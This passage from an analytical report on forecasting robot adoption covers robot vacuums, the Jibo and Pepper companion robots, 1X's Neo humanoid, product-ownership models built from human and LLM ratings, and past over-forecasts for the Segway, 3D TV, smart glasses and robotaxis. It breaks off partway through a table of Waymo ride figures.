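Companies would still be more likely to buy general-purpose robots where workers are scarce than where labour is cheap and easy to hire. Reliability could become a harder problem. Engineers arrange an industrial robot's workspace so that every part arrives in the same place, but a robot without those arrangements has to cope with misplaced parts, changing light and people walking past. General Motors' assembly plans depended on solving an easier version of this problem by 1990.

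A manufacturer whose robots suit many industries should depend less on any one of them, as GMFanuc did after 1987. Early sales may still go mostly to car makers, which are again among the first firms to test humanoid robots. Firms in every industry can also postpone buying equipment when money is short. Robot makers that build factories for several years of rapid growth would be vulnerable to the kind of pause in orders that ruined their American predecessors.

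## Robots in the home, from vacuum cleaners to the first humanoids

Households have been buying robots for more than twenty years, nearly all of them for cleaning floors. The American company iRobot launched its Roomba vacuum cleaner in September 2002 for about $200 and sold a million within roughly two years. Forecasters have repeatedly expected more versatile home robots to follow. The companion robots of the 2010s failed commercially. 1X's Neo, the first humanoid offered to households for general housework, had apparently not yet reached its first ordinary customers in early November 2026.

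### Robot vacuum cleaners

Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026, *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*) surveyed American adults in spring 2022 and again in January 2025, asking which of 65 products anyone in the household owned. The table shows the five products that were home robots, with the cordless vacuum cleaner for comparison.

| Product | On sale since | Owned in 2022 | Owned in 2025 |
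|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 2002 | 21.6% | 24.8% |
| Toy robot with AI | 2016 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Robot lawn mower | 2015 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Robot nanny | 2016 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Window-cleaning robot | 2010 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Cordless vacuum cleaner | 2010 | 31.5% | 43.5% |

A quarter of households after 22 years is slow compared with phones or colour television, but close to the ordinary vacuum cleaner, which on the S-curve described earlier was in about a fifth of American homes 22 years after its launch. The three-point rise between the surveys could be chance, since each had fewer than 700 respondents. The respondents also came from an online panel, and about two thirds were women, so national ownership may be several points higher or lower.

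Cordless vacuum cleaners spread faster, even though somebody still has to push them. One likely reason is that a cordless model can replace the old vacuum cleaner. A robot that can't climb stairs or clean a sofa is usually a second machine. (Some respondents may also have counted small hand-held models, which are much older than 2010.)

None of the other four robots was in more than about 2% of homes. The American figures for mowers may already be out of date, because *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that robot mowers are growing by over 300% a year. Still, only one of the five robots became common, and it does a chore that most homes need done every week on a flat floor.

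The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) puts worldwide sales of consumer robots at 20.1 million in 2024, of which 97% were for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning. Sales rose by 37% in 2025, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which implies about 27.5 million. Denain and Rivière instead count production of wheeled robots, most of which are robot vacuums. They estimate that makers produced 33 million in 2025, with output doubling every three and a half years.

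In 2024, by contrast, the federation recorded sales of just 536 robots that care for people at home. It explains that these robots have to cope with less orderly surroundings, work more closely with people and meet stricter requirements for safety and reliability. A general-purpose household robot would face the same demands.

### How iRobot lost the market it created

The Roomba's launch price was about $350 in 2025 dollars. Basic robot vacuums have stayed near or below that price, while makers charge more than $1,000 for models that also mop and have a dock that empties the dust and washes the mop. Robot vacuums therefore spread without a dramatic fall in price. Much of the improvement was in navigation and in reducing the owner's work.

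Chinese companies made many of these improvements first. Roborock, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Dreame sold robots that mapped rooms with lasers while iRobot relied mainly on cameras. The Chinese robots were also often cheaper. iRobot's revenue peaked at about $1.6 billion in 2021 and fell below $700 million in 2024. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion, but the two companies dropped the deal in January 2024 after European regulators opposed it. Later that year Roborock overtook iRobot as the world's largest seller by units, and four of the five largest makers were Chinese. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to be taken over by Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots.

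European and Asia-Pacific makers of consumer robots increased their sales by 16% in 2024, according to the trade publication Rocking Robots, which cites the federation's data. Sales in the Americas fell by 1%, which the publication attributes to a loss of market share in robot vacuums.

iRobot's sales alone would have given a badly misleading picture of demand after 2021, because its revenue more than halved while worldwide sales of robot vacuums grew. The same could happen with humanoids, where investors and journalists follow a few American companies closely. A pioneer's bankruptcy may say little about how many households want the product.

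### What forecasters expected in the 2000s

In 2004 the UN Economic Commission for Europe and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 600,000 domestic robots in use at the end of 2003, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners. They expected about four million by the end of 2007. This was a good forecast, since makers had sold somewhere between three and four million by then. The forecasters were looking only four years ahead at a product whose sales were already growing fast.

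Forecasts of more capable robots were much less accurate. In the mid-2000s, South Korea's information ministry brought together more than 30 companies and about 1,000 researchers to develop robots that would read to children, teach English and guard the house. The robots were to do most of their computing over the country's fast internet connections, which would keep the hardware cheap. The ministry hoped to see one in every home by 2013, according to some accounts, or between 2015 and 2020, according to others. One of its project managers personally hoped to do it by 2010. In 2020 most South Korean homes still had no robot, even counting robot vacuum cleaners.

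The plan was right about several things that might have seemed uncertain. South Korea got excellent internet connections, remote computing became cheap, and Korean factories installed more robots per worker than those of any other large manufacturing country. But although the ministry could help companies build household robots, families had little reason to buy them, because they could soon get most of what the robots offered from a tablet or phone.

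A forecast of spending was also too high. In "A Robot in Every Home", published in *Scientific American* in January 2007, Bill Gates reported a Japanese Robot Association prediction that personal robots would be a business worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. About 27.5 million consumer robots were sold in 2025, so their average price would have had to be over $1,800 to reach that figure, and most robot vacuums cost far less. Homes had far more robots than in 2007, but most were cheap machines that did one job.

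### Jibo and Pepper

Companion robots were the next attempt at a household robot with several uses. Jibo, a small robot with a round screen for a face, came from a company founded by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. It could turn towards a speaker, recognise members of the family, take photographs, answer questions and tell stories. In 2014 the company raised more than $3 million in advance orders, many of them at about $500. It planned to deliver the robot in 2015 but did not do so until late 2017, when the price was about $900.

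By then Amazon had been selling its Echo smart speaker for about three years. The Echo could also answer questions, set timers and play music, and its smallest version cost around $50. Jibo had a more appealing manner, but owners found it did little else. Jibo's maker sold its assets in 2018, and the following year owners learned that the servers the robot depended on would shut down. In the survey by Vartanova and colleagues, 39% of respondents had a smart speaker at home in 2022.

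Pepper, a child-sized humanoid on wheels, had much more funding. The Japanese technology group SoftBank put it on sale to consumers in June 2015 for 198,000 yen (about $1,600). Monthly charges brought the three-year cost to more than a million yen. The first thousand sold in a minute. SoftBank also leased Peppers to shops, banks and care homes, where they greeted people and gave simple information.

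SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020 because demand was weak, after producing about 27,000. Pepper could talk and gesture, but its hands were no use for housework, and businesses often found little for it to do once it stopped attracting attention. The rush for the first thousand showed that at least a thousand people in Japan were very keen to have one, but not how many more would sell.

The failures of Jibo and Pepper show that a robot has to compete with much cheaper devices at any task that needs only a screen, a speaker and an internet connection, and that such a device can appear during a two-year delay. They don't prove that people would reject a robot that could cook or do laundry, because neither Jibo nor Pepper could do those things.

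### Neo's price, orders and deliveries

1X, which began in Norway and now makes its robots in California, opened orders for Neo on 28 October 2025. Neo is five feet six inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and has a soft covering. Its motors move its body by pulling on tendons. The company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gives a price of $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month with later delivery. 1X planned to deliver mainly in the United States at first, and to other countries from 2027.

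Either option required a refundable $200 deposit, according to DroneXL (2025), and the subscription had a six-month minimum term. A subscriber could therefore try Neo for about $3,000 and then return it. 1X would need 40 monthly payments to collect the full purchase price, so it would bear much of the risk that customers lose interest.

1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers booked 10,000 Neos in five days, which is far more interest than Jibo attracted. But the deposits total only $2 million, 1% of the $200 million those customers would owe if they all bought the robot outright. The deposits were also refundable, so some customers probably paid to hold a place in the queue while they waited for reviews. The number of bookings is useful for planning a factory but is a poor measure of sales.

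The factory in Hayward, California, was running by April 2026, with more than 200 staff. 1X said the factory and a second site, due to open later that year, would be able to make up to 10,000 robots annually, and that automation would take production towards 100,000 a year or more by the end of 2027. It was giving the first robots to its employees to test at home, and warned that some customers would not receive theirs in 2026. By April, the company had made 17,000 motors at Hayward. Neo's two hands together have 44 powered joints, so if the 17,000 includes hand motors, it was enough for fewer than 400 robots.

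1X planned to deliver the first Neos to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called Neo "upcoming" and said that the chief executive had promised deliveries to homes that year. The article describes an employee who kept a detached Neo head, a factory reject, on a shelf and used it to choose films on a television. Koetsier suggests that the head may prove as useful as the hands and feet, because laundry and fetching drinks are still very hard for robots. If so, Neo has the same problem as Jibo, because a smart speaker can also put on a film, and Neo costs more than twenty times as much as Jibo did.

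### Remote operators

For chores that Neo can't yet do, an owner can book a session in which a 1X employee, called a 1X Expert, guides the robot remotely. 1X then uses the recording to help train the robot's software. eWeek expected operators to control the first wave of robots part of the time (*1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*).

Early buyers of NEO have to accept remote operation, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid*. They can mark rooms as off limits, blur what the operator sees and require their approval before a session starts. In a Wall Street Journal test summarised by Particle.news, remote operators performed most of the chores and the robot struggled with basic tasks.

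That test dates from the launch, and 1X has since announced large improvements. In January 2026, 1X (2026) said that new software, trained on internet video and data from robots, would let Neo attempt any request, even with objects and in rooms it had never encountered. Outside reports later in the year were more cautious. In February, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reported that Neo still needed help, moved slowly and ran for four hours on a charge. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by new hands that could sense touch and control their grip, but thought that everyday chores would still require more reliable autonomy. In late October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра still described Neo as a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры,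 но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

The International Federation of Robotics says that most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need a remote operator, even though companies sold about 7,000 full-size models in 2025.

Remote help is a sensible way to start, because the customer's laundry gets folded while the company collects training data, but it is expensive. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the $499 subscription pays for 25 hours a month, or less than six hours a week, and leaves nothing for the robot. Operators in a country with lower wages might cost $5 an hour, so the subscription would cover 100 hours a month, again with nothing left for the robot.

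The number of operators could also limit how fast 1X can expand. If every robot needed an hour of help a day, 10,000 robots would require about 1,750 operators working 40 hours a week, and 100,000 robots would require 17,500. The company therefore has to reduce the help each robot needs roughly as fast as it adds robots, or hire a large remote workforce.

### What people say they would pay

The consulting firm Altman Solon surveyed over 1,000 American consumers for *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), published a month after Neo's launch. About 65% of respondents were interested in owning an advanced home robot, and they most wanted help with cleaning, security, cooking, laundry and deliveries. They preferred humanoid robots, especially soft ones, to other shapes. About half worried about the safety of having a human-sized robot at home.

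Far fewer would pay anything like Neo's price. A quarter would not buy a home robot at any price, and 69% would not pay more than $5,000. Only about 5% would pay at least $10,000, half the price of a Neo. Even people who were interested in humanoids and knew something about them mostly had a price between $1,000 and $5,000 in mind.

Over half of respondents expected a robot to save them six hours a week or less, and 61% would pay no more than $14 for each hour saved. Six hours a week at $14 comes to $4,368 a year, close to the most that the majority would pay for the robot. Taken literally, these answers mean that people want a household robot to pay for itself in little more than a year, whereas American factories in the 1980s would wait two or three years for an industrial robot. At $4,368 a year, a $20,000 robot would take 4.6 years to pay for itself.

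Surveys like this usually overstate how many people will buy, because respondents can say yes without spending any money. The answers could also be too low, since only 15% of respondents described themselves as very familiar with such robots and nobody could have lived with one. Early mobile phone forecasts went wrong partly because forecasters were thinking of an expensive car phone. People who had watched a robot clean a friend's kitchen well might name a higher price.

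The price might also fall to meet them. Altman Solon cites a Goldman Sachs report that humanoid prices fell 40% in one year. Three such falls in a row would bring a $20,000 robot down to about $4,300, below the limit most respondents set. But one year's fall is weak evidence that prices will keep falling that fast for three more, and makers may spend some of the savings on better robots, as robot vacuum makers did.

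### Predicting ownership from how a product seems

A forecaster who doesn't trust deposits or surveys of buying intentions could instead compare a new product's qualities with those of products already on the market. Vartanova and colleagues tested this approach with their 65 products. In 2022, ownership ranged from 69% of respondents' homes for smart televisions to none for window-cleaning robots.

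The 678 respondents in 2022 each rated a random selection of the products they had heard of. They scored each product from one to seven on six attributes: usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, social influence, the availability of help and compatible products, and value for money. They answered for how people in general saw the product, so that those who did not own it could respond too. In 2026, Vartanova and colleagues put the same questions to two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without letting them search the web.

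The main model uses the first four attributes and the number of years the product has been on sale. Write s for the share of respondents who own a product. Then

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + b₁(usefulness) + b₂(ease) + b₃(enjoyment) + b₄(social influence) + c ln(age + 1)

The method does not allow b₁ to b₄ or c to be negative, and it shrinks them towards zero so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in a small data set. Ease of use matters most with all three sets of ratings. With Opus's ratings, a product that scores one standard deviation higher on ease has about twice the odds of ownership.

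For each test, Vartanova and colleagues removed one product, fitted the model to the other 64 and predicted the missing one. They then ran a harder test, predicting how much each product's ownership had changed between 2022 and 2025. For that test, they also gave the models the product's 2022 ownership. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Basis of the prediction | Level of ownership | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
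|---|---|---|
| No change | | 3.23 |
| Average of the other products | 15.1 | 3.02 |
| Years on sale | 14.4 | 2.56 |
| Years on sale and people's ratings | 12.0 | 2.55 |
| Years on sale and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 | 2.61 |
| Years on sale and Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 | 2.59 |

Opus's ratings halved the error in predicting ownership levels. When Vartanova and colleagues repeated the exercise 100 times with the ratings shuffled between products, the error was larger every time, so the ratings contain useful information. An average error of 7.1 points is still large for unpopular products, and 30 of the 65 products were in 7% of homes or fewer.

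The reason the language models' ratings worked better than people's is less clear. The models may have rated successful products more highly because their training data showed which ones had succeeded. Vartanova and colleagues checked for this by comparing older and newer versions of the models on 16 recent products. The newer versions were trained on data that showed how some of these products had fared, but did not consistently score the successes higher or the failures lower than the older versions did. This check could not cover the original 65 products, because even the older versions' training data included their outcomes.

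The ratings of social influence are a particular concern because the two language models gave similar ratings that hardly matched people's. The models seem to have rated how widely people use the product, which is very close to what the ratings are supposed to predict. This gives the ratings an advantage that they would not have for a product nobody owns yet.

The attributes did not help to predict change in ownership. Adding the ratings to a model that already included a product's age and its ownership in 2022 left the error about the same. Vartanova and colleagues point out that three years is a short time and that ownership of most of the products barely changed, so a longer study might find an effect. For now, the method gives a rough idea of how common a product like Neo might be once it is established, but no evidence about how quickly it would reach that level.

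### Predicted owners and planned production

Vartanova and colleagues also used the model to predict 2027 ownership of 11 products launched in 2025 and 2026. The predicted figure for Neo is 1.04% with Opus's ratings, seventh among the 11, and 0.44% with GPT-5.5's, which puts it ninth. The figure for a countertop cooking robot is about 4% with either set of ratings.

The United States has about 134 million households, so if these shares applied to the whole country, 1.4 million households would have a Neo in 2027 on Opus's ratings and 590,000 on GPT-5.5's. Robot lawn mowers had been on sale for ten years when the 2025 survey found them in 1% of homes.

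1X could not build that many even if everything went to plan. If it made 10,000 robots in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027, and put each in a different American home, 110,000 households would have one, or 0.08% of American households. The prediction from GPT-5.5's ratings is five times as high, and the one from Opus's ratings is nearly 13 times as high. The 110,000 figure is itself generous, because 1X aims to reach an annual rate of 100,000 only by the end of 2027. If its annual rate rose steadily from 10,000 to 100,000 during 2027, it would make about 65,000 robots over the two years, and some of those would go to employees or to customers abroad.

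The predictions are too high partly because the model includes no information about factories. It also leaves out price, because Vartanova and colleagues dropped the value-for-money ratings, which overlapped with the other attributes and made little difference to the results. That makes sense for air fryers and smart watches, but few of the 65 products cost more than a couple of thousand dollars, so the data can't show how a price of $20,000 affects ownership. The products had also been on sale for at least four years by the first survey, so the model's estimates for a product's first or second year are extrapolations.

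Repeating the survey in 2027 would hardly test the two predictions for Neo, which amount to seven and three owners among 680 respondents. Even if 1X built as many Neos as its highest target, a survey of that size would more likely than not find no owners.

Supply will therefore limit Neo's adoption more than demand until the end of 2027, and demand will matter more after that. In Altman Solon's survey, 5% of respondents would pay at least $10,000. If the same share of households were the only ones that would ever buy, the market would be 6.7 million homes. Post-war products took off, on average, at 1.7% of their market, which here would be about 114,000 homes. 1X's most optimistic production plans would bring Neo almost exactly to that point, if the people who put down $200 go on to pay the other $19,800.

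## The Segway, 3D television and smart glasses

1X is building factories before it knows how many households will pay the full price of a Neo. In 2001 the makers of the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, also planned a large factory before they had customers, and they never needed most of it. About ten years later, forecasts for 3D television and smart glasses were wrong, even though makers shipped more than a hundred million 3D sets and smart glasses eventually sold.

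### The Segway

The inventor Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway in December 2001. Its rider stood on a platform between two wheels and leaned forward to move. In Time's launch story, the venture capitalist John Doerr, one of the Segway's main backers, predicted that the company would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any company before it. Fortune's *The Segway rolls into the sunset* (2020) credits Kamen with this prediction. Kamen said he would stake his reputation on many people getting around on such machines within ten years.

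Later accounts tend to confuse what the factory could make with what the company expected to sell. The *Case study* of the Segway by NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, mentions a projection of 10,000 sales a week. That was probably the factory's planned output. Time reported that the New Hampshire plant would be able to make 40,000 Segways a month by the end of 2002, and The New Atlantis' *America at 10 M.P.H* gives 2,000 a day, which is 10,000 in a five-day week. The company expected to sell far fewer, perhaps 100,000 in the first year. Its financial director projected revenue of $350 million for 2002.

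Safety recalls provide a good count of Segway's actual sales. In September 2003, 18 months after sales began, Segway recalled nearly every machine it had sold, about 6,000 according to the American consumer safety regulator (CPSC, 2003). A second recall three years later covered about 23,500 (CPSC, *Segway Inc. Announces Recall to Repair Segway Personal Transporters*, 2006). Sales between the recalls were just under 6,000 a year, with no sign of rapid growth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Segway Is Dead, but Its Technology and Vision Lives On*, the total had reached about 140,000 by the end of production in 2020. The factory could have made that many in three and a half months at its planned capacity.

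Price was an obvious problem. Time's story said a consumer model would cost about $3,000, but the 2006 recall notice lists prices of $4,000 to $5,500. Nobody at Kamen's company had done market research on the price, according to a Slate article quoted in the Concord Monitor's *Why we're not known as the state that birthed Segway* (2021). Doerr pointed out that the first personal computers had also cost $3,000 to $5,000. But computers became cheaper and more useful every year, while people could still use later Segways only for the same short trips as the first.

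Another difficulty was that people might not need a Segway for those trips. Jeff Bezos, an early enthusiast, told Time that walking and driving both worked very well, and wondered whether there was anything in between. MIT Technology Review's *The Best Segue for Segway* (2003) argued that the Segway's success also depended on access to sidewalks. Kamen planned to sell first to police forces and the postal service, expecting that once their staff had ridden on sidewalks for a year, officials would find it hard to refuse everyone else. San Francisco and Walt Disney World banned Segways from their sidewalks anyway.

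Organisations remained the Segway's main customers. NCSES explains that a warehouse or shopping mall can provide charging, parking and a place to ride much more easily than a city can. Workplaces have a similar advantage for general-purpose robots, since a warehouse manager can clear the floor and train the staff.

*Understanding Unsuccessful Innovation*, an NCSES working paper, examined 19 failed innovations, mostly through press reports, and assigned each a single root cause. It attributes the Segway's failure to "no market demand", and lists the price, the lack of places to park, charge and ride, and legal bans as contributing problems. "No market demand" does little more than restate that few people bought a Segway, and two of the paper's other categories, regulatory restriction and insufficient complementary assets, would fit almost as well. Because the paper includes no successful products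 for comparison, it can't show which problems are fatal. Mobile phones succeeded even though the first ones were very expensive and needed an entire network of radio masts.

Later products suggest that some demand did exist. IEEE Spectrum notes that shared bicycles and electric scooters have since filled city sidewalks. Most riders pay per ride, so they don't need to spend $5,000 on a machine or find somewhere to keep it.

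One of the 19 cases was Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized Japanese household robot that folded clothes. It cost around $16,000 and took five to ten minutes to fold a T-shirt. At its 2018 demonstration it could not fold socks, and it jammed at least once. The working paper classes this failure as poor performance. Nearly every household has laundry to fold each week, so Laundroid, unlike the Segway, addressed a recurring need. But it worked too badly to show how many people would pay for a machine that folded laundry well.

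### Television sets that could show 3D

Television makers began selling 3D sets in large numbers in 2010, after the film *Avatar* drew huge audiences to 3D cinemas. Many of the forecasts in the press came from one market research firm, DisplaySearch.

| Forecast published | Year it was for | 3D sets shipped worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 2018 | 64 million |
| July 2010 | 2014 | 42.9 million |
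| October 2010 | 2014 | over 90 million |
| 2011 | 2014 | about 100 million |
| October 2012 | 2019 | about 180 million |

The first forecast appears in Widescreen Review's *3D Display Revenues Forecast To Reach $22B By 2018* (2010) and the second in Digital TV News' *3D TV Shipments Expected to Reach 3.4M in 2010* (2010). Three months later, DisplaySearch more than doubled its forecast for 2014 while cutting its estimate for 2010 and acknowledging that high prices and a lack of programmes had limited sales, according to Widescreen Review's *3D TV Not Growing As Fast As TV Makers Expected In 2010* (2010). TV Technology's *Sales of 3DTV Sets Expected to Reach 100M Worldwide by 2014* (2011) reports that the forecast rose again the next year.

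Shipments grew very quickly at first, from 2.3 million in 2010 to 24.1 million in 2011 and 41.5 million in 2012, according to Advanced Television's *Global 3D TV sales up 72%* (2013). They reached 45 million in 2013, according to Sports Video Group's *3D TV Sales Up 8.3% in 2013* (2014). The July 2010 forecast therefore looks slightly too low, since shipments passed its figure of 42.9 million a year early. Later forecasts were much too high. Satellite Markets' *TV to Drive Global Demand for 3D-Ready Devices* (2012) reported the forecast of 180 million, more than 80% of all the flat televisions sold worldwide in 2013. By 2019 none of the largest makers offered 3D.

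Even the accurate forecast was misleading to anyone who wanted to know how many people would watch 3D. In September 2012, *Who's watching?* (Nakashima, 2012) reported that, in the United States, ESPN's 3D sports channel was available in 60 million homes, about 6.9 million televisions could show 3D, and fewer than 115,000 homes were watching a 3D channel at any one time. About one home was watching for every 60 sets that could show 3D. The comparison is a little unfair, because most televisions are off at any moment and some owners watched 3D films on disc. But the audience was too small for Nielsen, the ratings company, to measure, and ESPN announced the following year that it would close the channel.

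People were buying 3D sets for reasons other than 3D. Makers put 3D into their larger and better televisions, so someone who wanted a big screen usually got 3D too. Tom Morrod, an analyst at the research firm IHS, told Nakashima that there was "very little direct consumer demand" for it. In surveys by another firm, NPD, the share of American consumers expecting to buy a 3D television fell from 25% to 14% in two years, according to Home Media Magazine, while unit sales rose by 32% in 2012 and were still growing slowly in 2013.

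Other warnings had appeared before DisplaySearch published its forecast for 2019. In November 2011 Leichtman Research Group surveyed 1,300 Americans who had seen 3D television, and 38% rated it three or below out of ten, twice as many as rated it eight or above. However, DisplaySearch was forecasting shipments, which were rising.

NCSES's *Case study* attributes the failure of 3D television to a shortage of things to watch, the need for a new disc player or cable box, and glasses that cost up to $100 and often worked with only one brand. Colour television had also started with few programmes and expensive sets, but a family that owned a colour set saw colour whenever a station broadcast it, whereas 3D required everyone in the room to put on glasses each time.

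This difference also undermined forecasters' comparisons. DisplaySearch compared the launch of 3D with that of LED-lit screens a year earlier, and an ESPN executive compared it with high-definition television. LED-lit screens and high-definition television both improved the picture for anyone who turned on the set. NCSES suggests that the mixed record of 3D films would have been a better guide.

Makers could easily drop 3D because few people had chosen a television for it. Vizio stopped offering it in 2013, Samsung in 2016, and LG and Sony in 2017. An LG manager told CNET that 3D was not a key factor in choosing a set and that owners did not seem to use it much (*Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*). In the United States, 3D models fell from 23% of television spending in 2012 to 8% in 2016.

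Robot sales could mislead forecasters in a similar way. A company might buy ten humanoids for a trial and leave them in a storeroom, or a family might buy one and soon go back to doing the chores themselves. All these robots would count as shipments, and might count towards the installed base if nobody checked whether they were still in use. The nearest equivalent of a viewing figure would be each robot's weekly hours of useful work, measured at least a year after delivery. Subscription renewals would also help, because a customer who has stopped using a robot has little reason to keep paying $499 a month.

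### Smart glasses

Google started selling Glass, a $1,500 headset with a camera and a small display above one eye, to developers and other early users in April 2013. Market research firms soon published forecasts for smart glasses in general.

| Forecaster | Published | Year it was for | Units shipped worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHS | April 2013 | 2016 | up to 6.6 million |
| Juniper Research | November 2013 | 2018 | 10 million |
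| ABI Research | 2014 | 2014 | over 2 million |
| ABI Research | March 2018 | 2022 | 32.7 million |

IHS was more cautious than the headlines about its forecast suggested. BGR (2013) reported that IHS called the 6.6 million figure an upside forecast and said shipments might total only about a million through 2016 if the high price put people off. Electronics360's *Smart Glass Shipments Set to Surge* (2013) and MediaPost's *10 Million Smart Glasses To Ship In Next 4 Years* (2013) both led with the higher forecast. In MediaPost's annual figures, shipments would grow from 124,000 in 2013 to 434,000 in 2014, 2.17 million in 2015 and 6.6 million in 2016. The last year made up 70% of the five-year total, so a one-year delay would have removed most of the forecast shipments.

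The Juniper forecast comes from Belic (2013), in *Research*. ABI Research's first forecast, in *Ninety Million Wearable Computing Devices Will Be Shipped in 2014* (2014), was nearly five times IHS's optimistic figure for the same year. Dow, in *This market is going to be HUGE, I tell ya*, quotes a prediction of 21 million Glass headsets a year by the end of 2018 without naming the forecaster. Dow, who works at a graphics research firm, suspects that clients' wishes influenced some of these numbers.

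ABI later counted 225,000 smart glasses shipped in 2017, according to Statista's *Smart glasses unit shipments worldwide in 2017 and 2022* (2018). IHS's optimistic forecast for 2016 was 29 times that number. If annual shipments were never higher before 2017, they totaled at most 1.1 million from 2012 to 2016, so IHS's pessimistic forecast was about right. ABI still expected shipments to reach 32.7 million by 2022, which would have required growth of about 170% a year.

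Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015. NCSES's *Case study* of the product says that it offered users little that was new, and that its developers had not properly considered privacy or how awkward it would be to wear. Most of the people Glass was meant for already had a phone that took photographs and showed messages. Glass found some use in industry, health care and science, where it was more useful to look up information about an object while working on it. As with the Segway, there was a workplace market, but it was much smaller than the forecast consumer market.

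Smart glasses eventually became a mass-market product. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, said in early 2025 that it had sold two million pairs since late 2023. It sold more than seven million smart glasses in 2025 and planned to be able to make ten million a year by the end of 2026. The company's 2025 sales passed IHS's upside forecast for the whole world nine years late, but were only about a fifth of the number ABI had expected for 2022.

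The glasses that sold were also different from the ones forecasters had in mind. The first Ray-Ban Meta models cost about $300, looked like ordinary glasses and had no display. They took photographs, played music and answered spoken questions, and the answers improved as language models did. Someone who fitted a Bass curve to shipments up to 2017 would have estimated a tiny market and could not have foreseen this product. The forecasters of 2013 were right that millions of people would eventually buy computerised glasses, but a company that hired staff and built factories for 2016 would have had to survive almost another decade of low sales.

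## Self-driving cars and robotaxis

Forecasts for self-driving cars, like those for smart glasses, were wrong mainly about timing. Between 2015 and 2019, several companies expected to have tens of thousands of driverless cars on the road within a few years. Waymo, which now leads the American market, had only about 4,000 in October 2026. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, are still one of the best precedents for general-purpose robots, because they have to work unsupervised among the public.

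### Forecasts for 2020 to 2025

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | Frost & Sullivan | 180,000 self-driving cars shipped worldwide by 2020 | At most a few thousand, nearly all test cars |
| 2016 | Business Insider | 10 million by 2020, including cars with driver assistance | Probably met, by cars that needed a driver |
| 2016 | Uber | Over 75,000 self-driving cars in 2019 | None in driverless service |
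| 2016 | Lyft | Most of its rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Almost none |
| About 2017 | Lyft | A billion self-driving rides a year by 2025 | About 14 million at Waymo |
| 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar | Up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis by about 2022 | A few hundred |
| 2019 | Elon Musk | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |

Business Insider's *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years* included a forecast from Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, that was far too high. Business Insider's own forecast of 10 million self-driving cars was more accurate only because it used a broad definition. The forecast counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from the driver, as The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* pointed out.

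Over four months in 2016, Uber raised its forecast for 2019 from 13,000 self-driving cars to over 75,000, according to Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* (2019). The forecast became public through a lawsuit. (FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* dates the 75,000 to 2022, but the forecast was wrong on either date.) *Uber Exec* (Huddleston, 2017) reports that Uber then agreed to buy up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos once the technology was ready. Uber gave up its self-driving unit after five years and $2.5 billion. By then its car could not go more than half a mile without a problem, according to Peers's *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business*.

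Lyft's president, John Zimmer, made the 2016 prediction in an essay covered by Krisher (2016), in *Exec*. The figure of a billion rides comes from company slides by Castor, which also include a prediction that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

Waymo's forecast was the best informed, because it already had cars driving on public roads with nobody in the front seat when Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced their partnership. Waymo now reportedly plans to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026), about five years later than it first hoped. Waymo (2018) also expected 20,000 cars to make about a million trips a day, or about 50 per car. In September 2026, its Californian cars averaged at most about 24 trips a day.

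Musk's forecast was so large because Tesla planned to update the software in cars that customers already owned, instead of building a million new ones. Owners could then rent out their cars as taxis. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019) reported that Tesla would keep 25% to 30% of the revenue. An update can reach a million machines quickly, but only once the software works.

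*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu et al., 2025) cites a review of predictions about self-driving cars. The review found that companies and investors were more optimistic than government agencies and academic researchers, and that no prediction about cars that take over the driving from a person had come true by September 2022. In 2016 the research firm IHS predicted nearly 21 million self-driving cars worldwide by 2035 (Fortune, 2016). If there are 10,000 driverless cars today, the number would have to more than double every year for nine years to reach that total.

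### Robotaxis in service by late 2026

Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The table shows Waymo's monthly rides in California. The first two figures come from Contrary Research. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the last figure and the 50% growth rate from which the 2025 figure is calculated.

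| Month | Waymo rides in California | Multiple of the figure above |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 12,000 | |
| August 2024 | 312,000 | 26 |
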